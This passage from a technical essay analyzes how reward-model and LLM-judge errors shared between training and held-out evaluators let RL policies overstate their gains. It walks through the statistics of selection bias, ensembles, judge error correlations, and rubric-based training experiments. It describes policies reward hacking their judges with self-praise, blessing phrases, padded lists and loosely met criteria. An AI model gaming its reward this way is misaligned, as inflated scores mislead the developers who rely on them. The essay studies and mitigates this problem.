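A neural policy would violate several of the criterion's conditions. The solution has to be very close to an optimum, but developers often stop reinforcement learning early. $H$ has to be invertible, but a large network usually has many directions in which changing the weights barely affects the objective. The criterion also needs data points that determine the loss of any decision, but a preference comparison covers only two recorded responses. To judge a new response from such comparisons, a developer has to use a reward model, whose errors are the original problem.

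*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) studies a problem closer to reward optimization, in which one chooses $x$ from a known set to maximize $\sum_j \mu_j x_j$ with only noisy, unbiased estimates of the values $\mu_j$. A policy's expected reward has this form if $x_j$ is the probability of response $j$ and $\mu_j$ is its true reward.

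Their correction measures how the best attainable score changes with the amount of noise. Write the estimates as $\mu_j + s g_j$, where $s$ is the size of the noise and each $g_j$ is standard normal, and let $v(s)$ be the expected score of the best $x$. For a small change in $s$ we can treat the best $x$ as fixed, so

$$s\,v'(s) = E\Big[\sum_j s\,g_j\,x_j\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the noise in the winning score, which is exactly the overstatement. For the ten checkpoints $v(s) = 0.50 + 1.54s$, so at $s = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.15. We can also estimate the overstatement without a formula for $v$ by adding noise to the scores. Adding enough to raise the variance of each score by 10% increases the winner's average score by 0.0075, and multiplying that increase by 20 gives 0.15 again.

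In one example, 14 items are worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1, and a decision-maker picks every item whose three noisy measurements have a positive average. The measured total of the picked items averages 18.36, while their true total averages 2.97. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates −1.86 because it tests choices made with two measurements instead of three, similar to the half-data problem. The correction gives 2.95.

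To extend this method to language models, a developer would add noise to the train reward model's scores, repeat the reinforcement learning and measure how much the final train score rises. The noise would have to resemble split-specific error, including its correlations across similar responses. Training would also have to get close to the optimum every time, and because the rise would be small, the developer might need many runs to detect it. The theory of Gupta and colleagues covers simpler policies, which adjust each estimate by a linear formula and then use the results to solve the optimization problem.

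### Unbiased before selection

Bastani and colleagues point out that all such corrections assume the estimates were unbiased before selection. This is true when there is a finite list of options and each estimate is a plain average of measured outcomes, as in an A/B test. For the ten checkpoints, the average score on randomly chosen prompts is an unbiased estimate of the score that the same held-out reward model would give over all prompts. The intervals are honest for that score, but they are honest for true reward only if the held-out model's errors average out over the checkpoints' responses. Errors it shares with the train model would not average out.

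## Does separate training data make the two models' errors independent?

Splitting the preference data keeps the two reward models' chance errors unrelated, but it doesn't stop both models from overrating the same responses. Bastani and colleagues study the same problem outside AI. In fields such as pricing, medicine and refugee resettlement, analysts fit a model to past outcomes, search for the policy with the best predicted results, and then often use a model to estimate how much that policy would help. A few make this estimate with a separate model, trained on data that wasn't used to fit the first. Two worked examples in the paper show why this may not be enough.

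### A straight line and a tent

The simpler one is the fitted-line example from earlier, where the outcome $f(t)$ rises to 1 at $t = 0.9$ and drops to 0 at $t = 1$, like a lopsided tent. If we move the peak to any point $t_0$, and past treatments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope of the fitted line is

$$\beta = \frac{E[t f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)/6}{1/3} = \frac{1+t_0}{2}.$$

The line predicts this same outcome at $t = 1$, the treatment the analyst chooses. Its mean squared error over the historical data is $(1-t_0)(3+t_0)/12$, which shrinks as the peak moves right.

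| Peak of the tent ($t_0$) | Variation in outcomes that the line explains | Predicted outcome at $t = 1$ | True outcome at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 0.9995 | 0 |

The line gets better at predicting ordinary cases, but its prediction for the chosen treatment gets slightly worse. With $t_0 = 0.9$, its average prediction is 0.475, slightly below the true average of 0.5. The overstatement for the chosen treatment is still entirely shared error, so a separate sample wouldn't reveal it.

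Few real outcomes drop so suddenly. Bastani and colleagues needed the sharp drop because their example has only one variable. They argue that real problems with many variables leave much more room for a small region where the model is badly wrong. That probably applies to reward models too, since responses can vary in many ways.

### A correct model with a penalty

The line fails because no straight line can match a tent. In the other example, the model can represent the truth exactly. Refugees go to location A or location B, and each refugee has one characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is $bx$ plus noise at both locations, with $b > 0$, so no assignment can raise the average outcome above zero. With $t = 0$ for A and $t = 1$ for B, the analyst fits

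$$\beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 t x,$$

which is exactly right when the coefficients are 0, $b$ and 0.

Suppose nearly all past refugees went to B. Then $x$ and $tx$ are almost always equal, and the data show only that $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = b$, not how to divide $b$ between the two. Analysts often use ridge regression in this case, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a given sum $b$, the penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, so each comes out close to $b/2$.

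At B the model correctly predicts $bx$, but at A it predicts $bx/2$. For anyone with $x$ below zero, $bx/2$ is the higher number, so the model sends all of those people to A and everyone else to B. The average outcome it predicts is

$$E[bx\,\mathbf{1}(x \ge 0)] + E\!\left[\tfrac{b}{2}x\,\mathbf{1}(x<0)\right] = \frac{b}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20\,b,$$

and none of that gain is real. A model fitted to a separate sample divides $b$ in the same way and confirms the prediction. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows, the model's error on ordinary cases can shrink to zero, and so can the difference between models from separate samples, while the false gain stays above roughly $0.13b$.

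Their proof lets A's share of the refugees shrink as the data grow. If the share stays fixed, we can calculate the false gain that would remain with unlimited data:

| Share of refugees at A | Penalty $\lambda$ | False gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | $0.18b$ |
| 1% | 0.01 | $0.13b$ |
| 1% | 0.001 | $0.03b$ |
| 10% | 0.01 | $0.03b$ |

The false gain depends mainly on how large the penalty is relative to the share of data at A. An analyst who relaxes the penalty as data accumulate will eventually eliminate the false gain. With no penalty, the estimates are right on average and sample splitting works, but predictions for A are very noisy.

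Reward models resemble this example. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as a weighted sum of features computed by a pretrained language model, which number 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Suppose annotators care only about correctness, but the correct answers in the data are nearly always the confident ones. A penalized fit could split the credit equally between correctness and confidence. A confident wrong answer would then earn half the reward of a correct one, and a reward model trained on the other half of the data would make the same error. This is only an analogy, because developers usually adjust all of a reward model's weights, not just the final layer.

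### How analysts report their gains

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how common this kind of evaluation is. The search returned 875 papers. A language model selected 111 based on their titles and abstracts, and the researchers read these and confirmed that 55 fitted a model to data, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two of these used a model to estimate the improvement.

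Of those 53 papers, 35 used the same model to optimize and to evaluate. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The most common defenses were that the model predicted accurately (25 papers) and that the results were stable across subsamples (19). The models in the tent and ridge examples are both accurate and stable. Nine papers gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

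Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee resettlement, where researchers had reported that algorithms could raise employment by 22% to 75%. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the refugee and one for the location. Moving someone with good prospects to a good location therefore helped no more than moving anyone else there. With every location full, no assignment could change the expected employment rate.

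They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000 to 43 locations, and then used the same models to estimate the benefit. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the best-known study, gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. The other two types, a penalized logistic regression and a version of random forests, gave smaller estimates that were just as false.

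The simulation trained its alternative evaluation models on bootstrap samples, which draw refugees at random with replacement from the original training data. Each sample contains about 63% of the original refugees, so some of the chance errors carry over. Bootstrapping reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, removed most of it for the random forests, and didn't reduce it for the logistic regression. The logistic regression is the most informative case because its form didn't match the simulated world and it was stable enough to make the same mistakes on every sample. But the simulation didn't test completely separate data, so the claim that a false gain would survive such a split rests on the theory.

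### The reply from the refugee researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Several of those researchers then checked their results against real outcomes in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). Past placements were close to random, so some refugees had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. The researchers used those refugees' employment outcomes, either alone or to correct the model's predictions (a form of importance weighting).

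In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. The three new estimates of that gain were 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. With newer data and a different model, the predicted gain was 8.4 points and the new estimates were 8.5, 8.6 and 4.3 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse didn't drive the original results.

That conclusion is a little too strong. They ran ten analyses with three estimates each, and although all 30 estimates are positive, six of the 95% intervals include zero and a seventh starts at zero. The narrowest interval for the original data with the original placement method runs from 1.1 to 20.6 points. So unlike the gain in the simulation, this one is probably not wholly false, but much of the 13.2 points could be. Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't show that the real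 policies are ineffective.

Bansak and colleagues also explain why a model might understate the gain. Boosted trees include several kinds of regularization that can flatten predictions, making the best matches look worse than they are. Their newer model is Bayesian, so Dawid's argument about posteriors applies to it if the prior is reasonable.

So regularization can produce errors in either direction. In the ridge example, the penalty would do no harm if it applied only to $\beta_3$, the coefficient that lets the locations differ. The fit would then set $\beta_3$ near zero, and the model would predict almost no gain. The effect depends on what a model assumes where it has little data. A model that assumes the options are alike will tend to predict small gains, while one that extends a pattern from elsewhere can predict gains that don't exist.

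### Where reward models get the same errors

A reward model's biases come largely from the pretrained language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two pretrained models, Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data. In one test, the reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Early in training, the Llama version favored words about agency and the Gemma version favored words about communion, but the difference faded as training went on. In another pair, whose training method preserved more of the original language model, a striking difference remained after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favor responses written by the language model they are built on. If a developer builds both reward models on the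 same pretrained model, they will share these biases.

The two models can also share errors that come from the annotators and their instructions, because a random split leaves the same habits and misunderstandings in both halves of the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in four reward models to the dataset that all four had learned from. Several of the features it studied were noticeably unbalanced in that dataset, and the paper suggests that reward models turn such modest imbalances into much stronger preferences.

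Both halves also contain the same kinds of responses, so both models must extrapolate to the same unfamiliar kinds. In the preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues used for a chat assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, and annotators chose them no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists, and this happened with several different reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way to responses far from their training data.

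Regularization can also affect both reward models equally. Even without an explicit ridge penalty, stopping training early or keeping the weights close to their pretrained values can have a similar effect. Two models that handle missing information by the same rule will fill the same gaps in the same way.

### What changes when only the random seed changes?

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of the agreement between reward models comes from pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds.

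Each reward model selected the best of $n$ responses, and the other reward models then scored that response. The table uses these results to show how much of the gain in train score disappeared when another reward model scored the response. It uses $n = 64$ for summaries and $n = 32$ for chat responses.

| Task and reward model size | Same pretraining, new fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed |
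|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 6% | 20% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 8% | 26% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 11% | 24% |
| Chat, 220 million | 8% | 22% |
| Chat, 770 million | 10% | 21% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 11% | 19% |

Reward models with the same pretraining consistently miss part of the problem. For summaries with the largest reward models, the gap between models with different pretraining is 24% of the gain at $n = 2$, almost the same as at $n = 64$. The Gaussian model of best-of-n predicts a constant fraction like this, so the models probably disagreed from the start.

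These percentages give a rough estimate of how much of their error the two models share. In the Gaussian model, the fraction of the gain that survives equals the correlation between the two models' scores. For the largest summary models, that correlation would be about 0.89 with the same pretraining and 0.76 without it. If half of the variance in the scores reflected true reward, as in the running example, the models would share about 77% of their error variance with the same pretraining and 52% without it. Both figures count errors from the particular preference dataset as shared, because every model learned from the same one. Training the two models on separate halves of the data would lower both figures.

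The experiment also gives direct evidence that a reward model trained on the same preferences can score policies too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their reinforcement-learning policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and then with a general language model not trained on that data. The language model's scores revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved away from the base policy.

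### Does averaging several reward models help?

If one reward model's errors are partly accidental, a developer can train several and optimize against the group, or ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early and optimistic test of this idea. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds, using labels from a larger reward model that also supplied the gold score. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

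The five reward models' scores were combined in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two rules are more cautious, and they showed no overoptimization with best-of-n, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

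This setup leaves out annotator mistakes that all five reward models could learn, which are an important kind of shared error. The gold model produced the labels and also defined the right answer, so the only wrong labels were the random flips.

Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from real people and reached a more mixed conclusion. When a single reward model of 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries, their larger reward model scored it above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. But in reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 still lowered the score, from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the average of five separately pretrained ones.

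The decomposition explains why averaging helps only up to a point. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. In the running example, where half of the error variance is shared, averaging has these effects on the best of 16:

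| Reward models averaged | True reward | Overstatement from split-specific error | Overstatement from shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 | 0 | 0.72 |

The choice improves and most of the selection bias goes away, but exploitation of shared error increases slightly, as it did when we doubled the data. Penalizing disagreement doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement among such models is proportional to $1-\rho$, so it vanishes when they all make the same mistake.

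*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds how much reward a policy loses from training on an imperfect reward model by the distance between that model and the true reward. It uses this bound to show how quickly averaging reward models helps. But when all the models come from one recipe, their average approaches the true reward plus their shared error, so averaging can't remove all of the distance.

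*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with more varied evaluators. Several language models judged a policy's solutions to math word problems, and the policy trained on their combined verdict. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. But late in training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved of even when the answer was wrong.

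### How strongly are errors correlated across models?

Language models can share many errors even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions, though not with split reward models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities.

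Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how plausible each wrong answer is before judging whether a pair agrees unusually often. Plausible wrong answers are still a problem for a held-out reward model if they mislead both models.

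Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

The most useful studies for comparison with the running example correlate the errors of language models acting as judges. A panel of $J$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ carries about as much information as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and for three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it for 21 judges of product labels, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)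 for nine judges, which were all wrong at once on 5.1% of items. The last column shows how much of the running example's overstatement of 1.25 would remain in a held-out score if the two reward models' errors had the same correlation.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Overstatement left in held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
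| *SynthAVE*, 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.70 |

The frontier judges were right 91–93% of the time on these comparisons, so the better judges made fewer errors but had more of them in common. The average correlation between the frontier judges' errors and the open-weight judges' errors was only 0.07.

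The last column is only a rough guide, because these studies record whether a judge was wrong, not by how much. Reducing errors to right or wrong usually lowers the correlation. If two judges are each wrong half of the time, a correlation of 0.39 between their mistakes corresponds to almost 0.6 between underlying normally distributed errors. Close calls raise the correlation, since judges with unrelated errors still tend to fail on the same difficult items. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between frontier judges stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

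Two reward models from one recipe probably share more error than most of these judges do. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Those two judges learned from the same data, so training on separate data would lower the correlation somewhat. A held-out reward model from the same recipe would probably keep at least a third of the overstatement, and quite possibly more than half.

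All of these correlations describe ordinary responses, and optimization can change them. When Eisenstein and colleagues tracked reward models during reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged, especially between models with different pretraining. Split-specific error was evidently growing, but the same policies were also learning behaviors that every reward model scored highly. A correlation measured before training can't show whether split-specific or shared error will grow faster.

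## Do judges from other model families see what a split reward model misses?

Two reward models trained with the same recipe can share much of their error, so a developer might prefer a held-out evaluator from a different company. The most detailed tests of this idea come from rubric-based training, in which a language model scores each response against a written list of criteria. In these tests, the held-out evaluator is a stronger language model or a panel of models from different families. Such judges catch many of the training judge's mistakes, but if they use the same list of criteria, they miss any flaws in the list itself.

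### How rubric-based training works

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. For a medical question, one criterion might ask whether the response names at least three symptoms, and another whether it advises seeing a doctor. A language model acting as judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge credits criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

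$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Some rubrics list undesirable things, and a response earns each item's weight by avoiding it. The experiments below all use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. A judge that is equally lenient with every response therefore does little harm.

Adding up many verdicts also averages out random mistakes. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that if each verdict has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the reward's noise has variance

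$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The variance falls by a factor of 30 with 30 equally weighted criteria, but only by a factor of 7.5 with one criterion of weight 10 and twenty of weight 1. Averaging doesn't help when the judge makes the same kind of mistake on many criteria.

Errors of that kind also do more damage in training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. But wrong acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger can make its performance stall or collapse, even if they are rare at first. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

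### A panel of three judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the results but had no influence on training. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

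The training judge and the panel scored the same responses with the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their rewards comes from differences in their verdicts. This is the case of two different recipes in the earlier decomposition. The gap includes the effect of flaws that only the training judge has, while the effect of flaws in the rubric cancels out.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, but the panel's reward rose much less. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36. With the strong judge, the training and panel rewards stayed close throughout.

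To find out how much of the training reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they collected responses to the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited ($N = 1$) if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. It counts as rejected ($J = 1$) if all three panel members say the response doesn't meet it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the panel rejects:

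$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where the sums run over all prompts and criteria.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With larger policies of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

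The contrast is supported by an outside benchmark, HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 graded medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The weak-judge policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so they can't say how much these curves would vary between training runs.

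They also propose a check that doesn't need a panel. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward in every run, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. A developer could use this check to decide when to stop training. But it treats a response that follows the rubric as the ideal, so it can't reveal a bad rubric.

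### Is every rejected credit a sign of exploitation?

The exploitation rate has its own selection bias. It covers only criteria whose verdict has just changed from no to yes, and random errors cause such changes even when the policy has learned nothing.

Suppose a policy has stopped changing and is graded on 1,000 equally weighted criteria. Its responses always meet 200 of them, and the training judge always credits those. At each checkpoint, the judge also wrongly credits a random 10% of the other 800, which the responses never meet. So 80 of the judge's 280 credits, or 29%, are wrong. The 200 correct credits are never new, but on average 72 of the wrong ones are new at each checkpoint. Because every new credit is wrong, the exploitation rate is 100% even though the policy isn't exploiting the judge.

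Real judges and policies are less extreme, but we can make a rough estimate of how many rejections to expect without learning. On the starting model's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel's reward for that model was 0.246, so the judge must have credited about 24.6 + 10.3 − 6.8 = 28.1% of the criteria. About 37% of its credits were therefore wrong before training began. The same calculation for all four runs gives:

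| Training judge and field | Wrong credits before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 37% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 43% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 18% | 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 17% | 19–28% |

These estimates could be too high or too low. They count a credit as wrong if a majority of the panel rejects it, while the exploitation rate counts only credits that all three members reject, which pushes the estimates up. But new credits are probably wrong more often than old ones, as in the example, which would push the estimates down.

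In medicine, the verifier's ordinary errors could explain nearly all of the weak judge's starting rate and all of the strong judge's rate. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Some exploitation may remain with a stronger judge, but a steady rate of 15–21% doesn't establish that.

Some of the rejections may also be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of responses graded by medical experts, the strong training judge scored 80.2 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. So the panel is a better guide than the weak judge, but not clearly better than the strong one.

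The rising rates under the weak judge are harder to explain by chance, although random errors could account for part of the rise. While a policy is still improving, its new correct credits make random errors a smaller share of all new credits. If the policy in the example also gained about 72 correct credits per checkpoint, its exploitation rate would be 50%, and it would jump to 100% when the improvement stopped. But random errors disappear as often as they appear, so they can't make the training reward keep rising while the panel's reward stalls. The weak-judge runs therefore do show exploitation, even though the rate isn't a good measure of how much.

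A developer could remove the selection bias in two ways. The first is to sample two sets of responses from one frozen checkpoint, treat them as consecutive checkpoints, and calculate the exploitation rate. The policy learns nothing between the two sets, so the rate between real checkpoints would point to learning only if it were higher than this baseline. The second is to ignore which credits are new and track the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the panel rejects. In the example, this share averages 8% at every checkpoint, as it should for a policy that isn't changing.

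### Watching for a fall

*Rubric Dropout* tracks the second quantity and calls it overclaiming. Its training judge is also GPT-4o-mini, and its gold judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Both judges scored the policy every 20 training steps on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. In the medical run described earlier, the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

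The training judge's errors were almost all on the lenient side. After 600 steps of medical training, it credited 41.5% of criteria that the gold judge rejected, and rejected only 2.5% that the gold judge credited. The gold judge accepted about half of the criteria, so random errors would have been spread more evenly. But the gap between the judges was already large at the start of training, so its size doesn't show how much the policy has exploited the training judge.

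For this reason, *Rubric Dropout* looks at whether the curves diverge, not at the size of the gap. As with split reward models, a constant bias can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. The paper acknowledges, however, that if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, its score could fall without a real loss of quality. The responses suggest that the loss was real. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit.

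The proposed remedy leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them is fair. On average this doesn't change which responses the reward favors, but it makes the reward less reliable for a response whose advantage comes from a single criterion. With half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

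Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given scores of 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, both higher than continuing with dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford to use a gold judge to decide when to stop.

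### Planting a known bias

In the experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues planted the bias in the training reward themselves, which avoids uncertainty about the gold judge. They model a score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true reward stays flat or falls. This definition excludes random noise and the running Gaussian example, where true reward rises along with the score. It also excludes a policy that exploits a bias while its true reward still rises.

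They tried four biases, which rewarded particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They tested each on instruction following and on medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478, and never did in the other two. A flaw in a judge may therefore have no effect on training if the policy rarely produces responses that benefit from it.

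The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good responses. Early in training, blessing phrases in medical answers had about the same odds of appearing in successful and unsuccessful responses, and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise in instruction following had about half the odds of appearing in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. So the most quickly exploited flaws may be the hardest to notice at first, because the policy is also getting better.

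Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs, without access to the unbiased score. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed three of the six. This comparison includes only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

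Outside judges can miss the damage from reward hacking. The policy that learned to praise itself fell from 31.7% to 23.7% on a benchmark of verifiable instructions, while training without the bias raised the score to 33.3%. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bias scored 8.5. The difference is small, but the outside judge's scores don't show the damage. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which both a stronger held-out judge and a different judge on another benchmark gave high scores to responses that exploited the training judge.

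### Do weak and strong judges fail in the same ways?

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the training judge accepted a response that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it credited something the response had implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something related to the requirement but different from it. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed between fields or during training.

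The strong judge seems to have a milder version of the weak judge's problem, as we would expect if language models share a tendency to read criteria loosely. This doesn't prove that the two judges fail on the same criteria. Many criteria have several parts, for example, and any judge that sometimes reads carelessly will make mistakes on those. The count also includes only mistakes that all three panel members caught, so it misses any errors the panel shares with the training judge.

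### The same judges without the rubric

Removing the rubric tests for shared error more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the completeness of the policy's responses rose from 4.56 to 5.63 with training. But factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The training judge and the panel gave similar rewards throughout this run, so a developer who used the panel with the rubric as a held-out evaluator would have found almost no gap and concluded that the policy had improved.

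However, the instructions for the comparison without the rubric favored concise responses. Judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors. The trained policy's responses were almost three times as long as the starting model's, so these instructions probably explain part of the reversal. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying, because longer responses aren't necessarily less accurate.

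Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics leave too much out. About 90% of the weight rewards a response for including something, and only 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench gives more weight to what a response should avoid, and the reversal was much smaller there, with overall quality down by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but they didn't test it by retraining with different rubrics.

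*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but disputes the explanation. One judge's score for the policy rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria not used in training. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference must come from the criteria. A second judge, from the same family as the training judge, found a smaller loss on the physicians' criteria.

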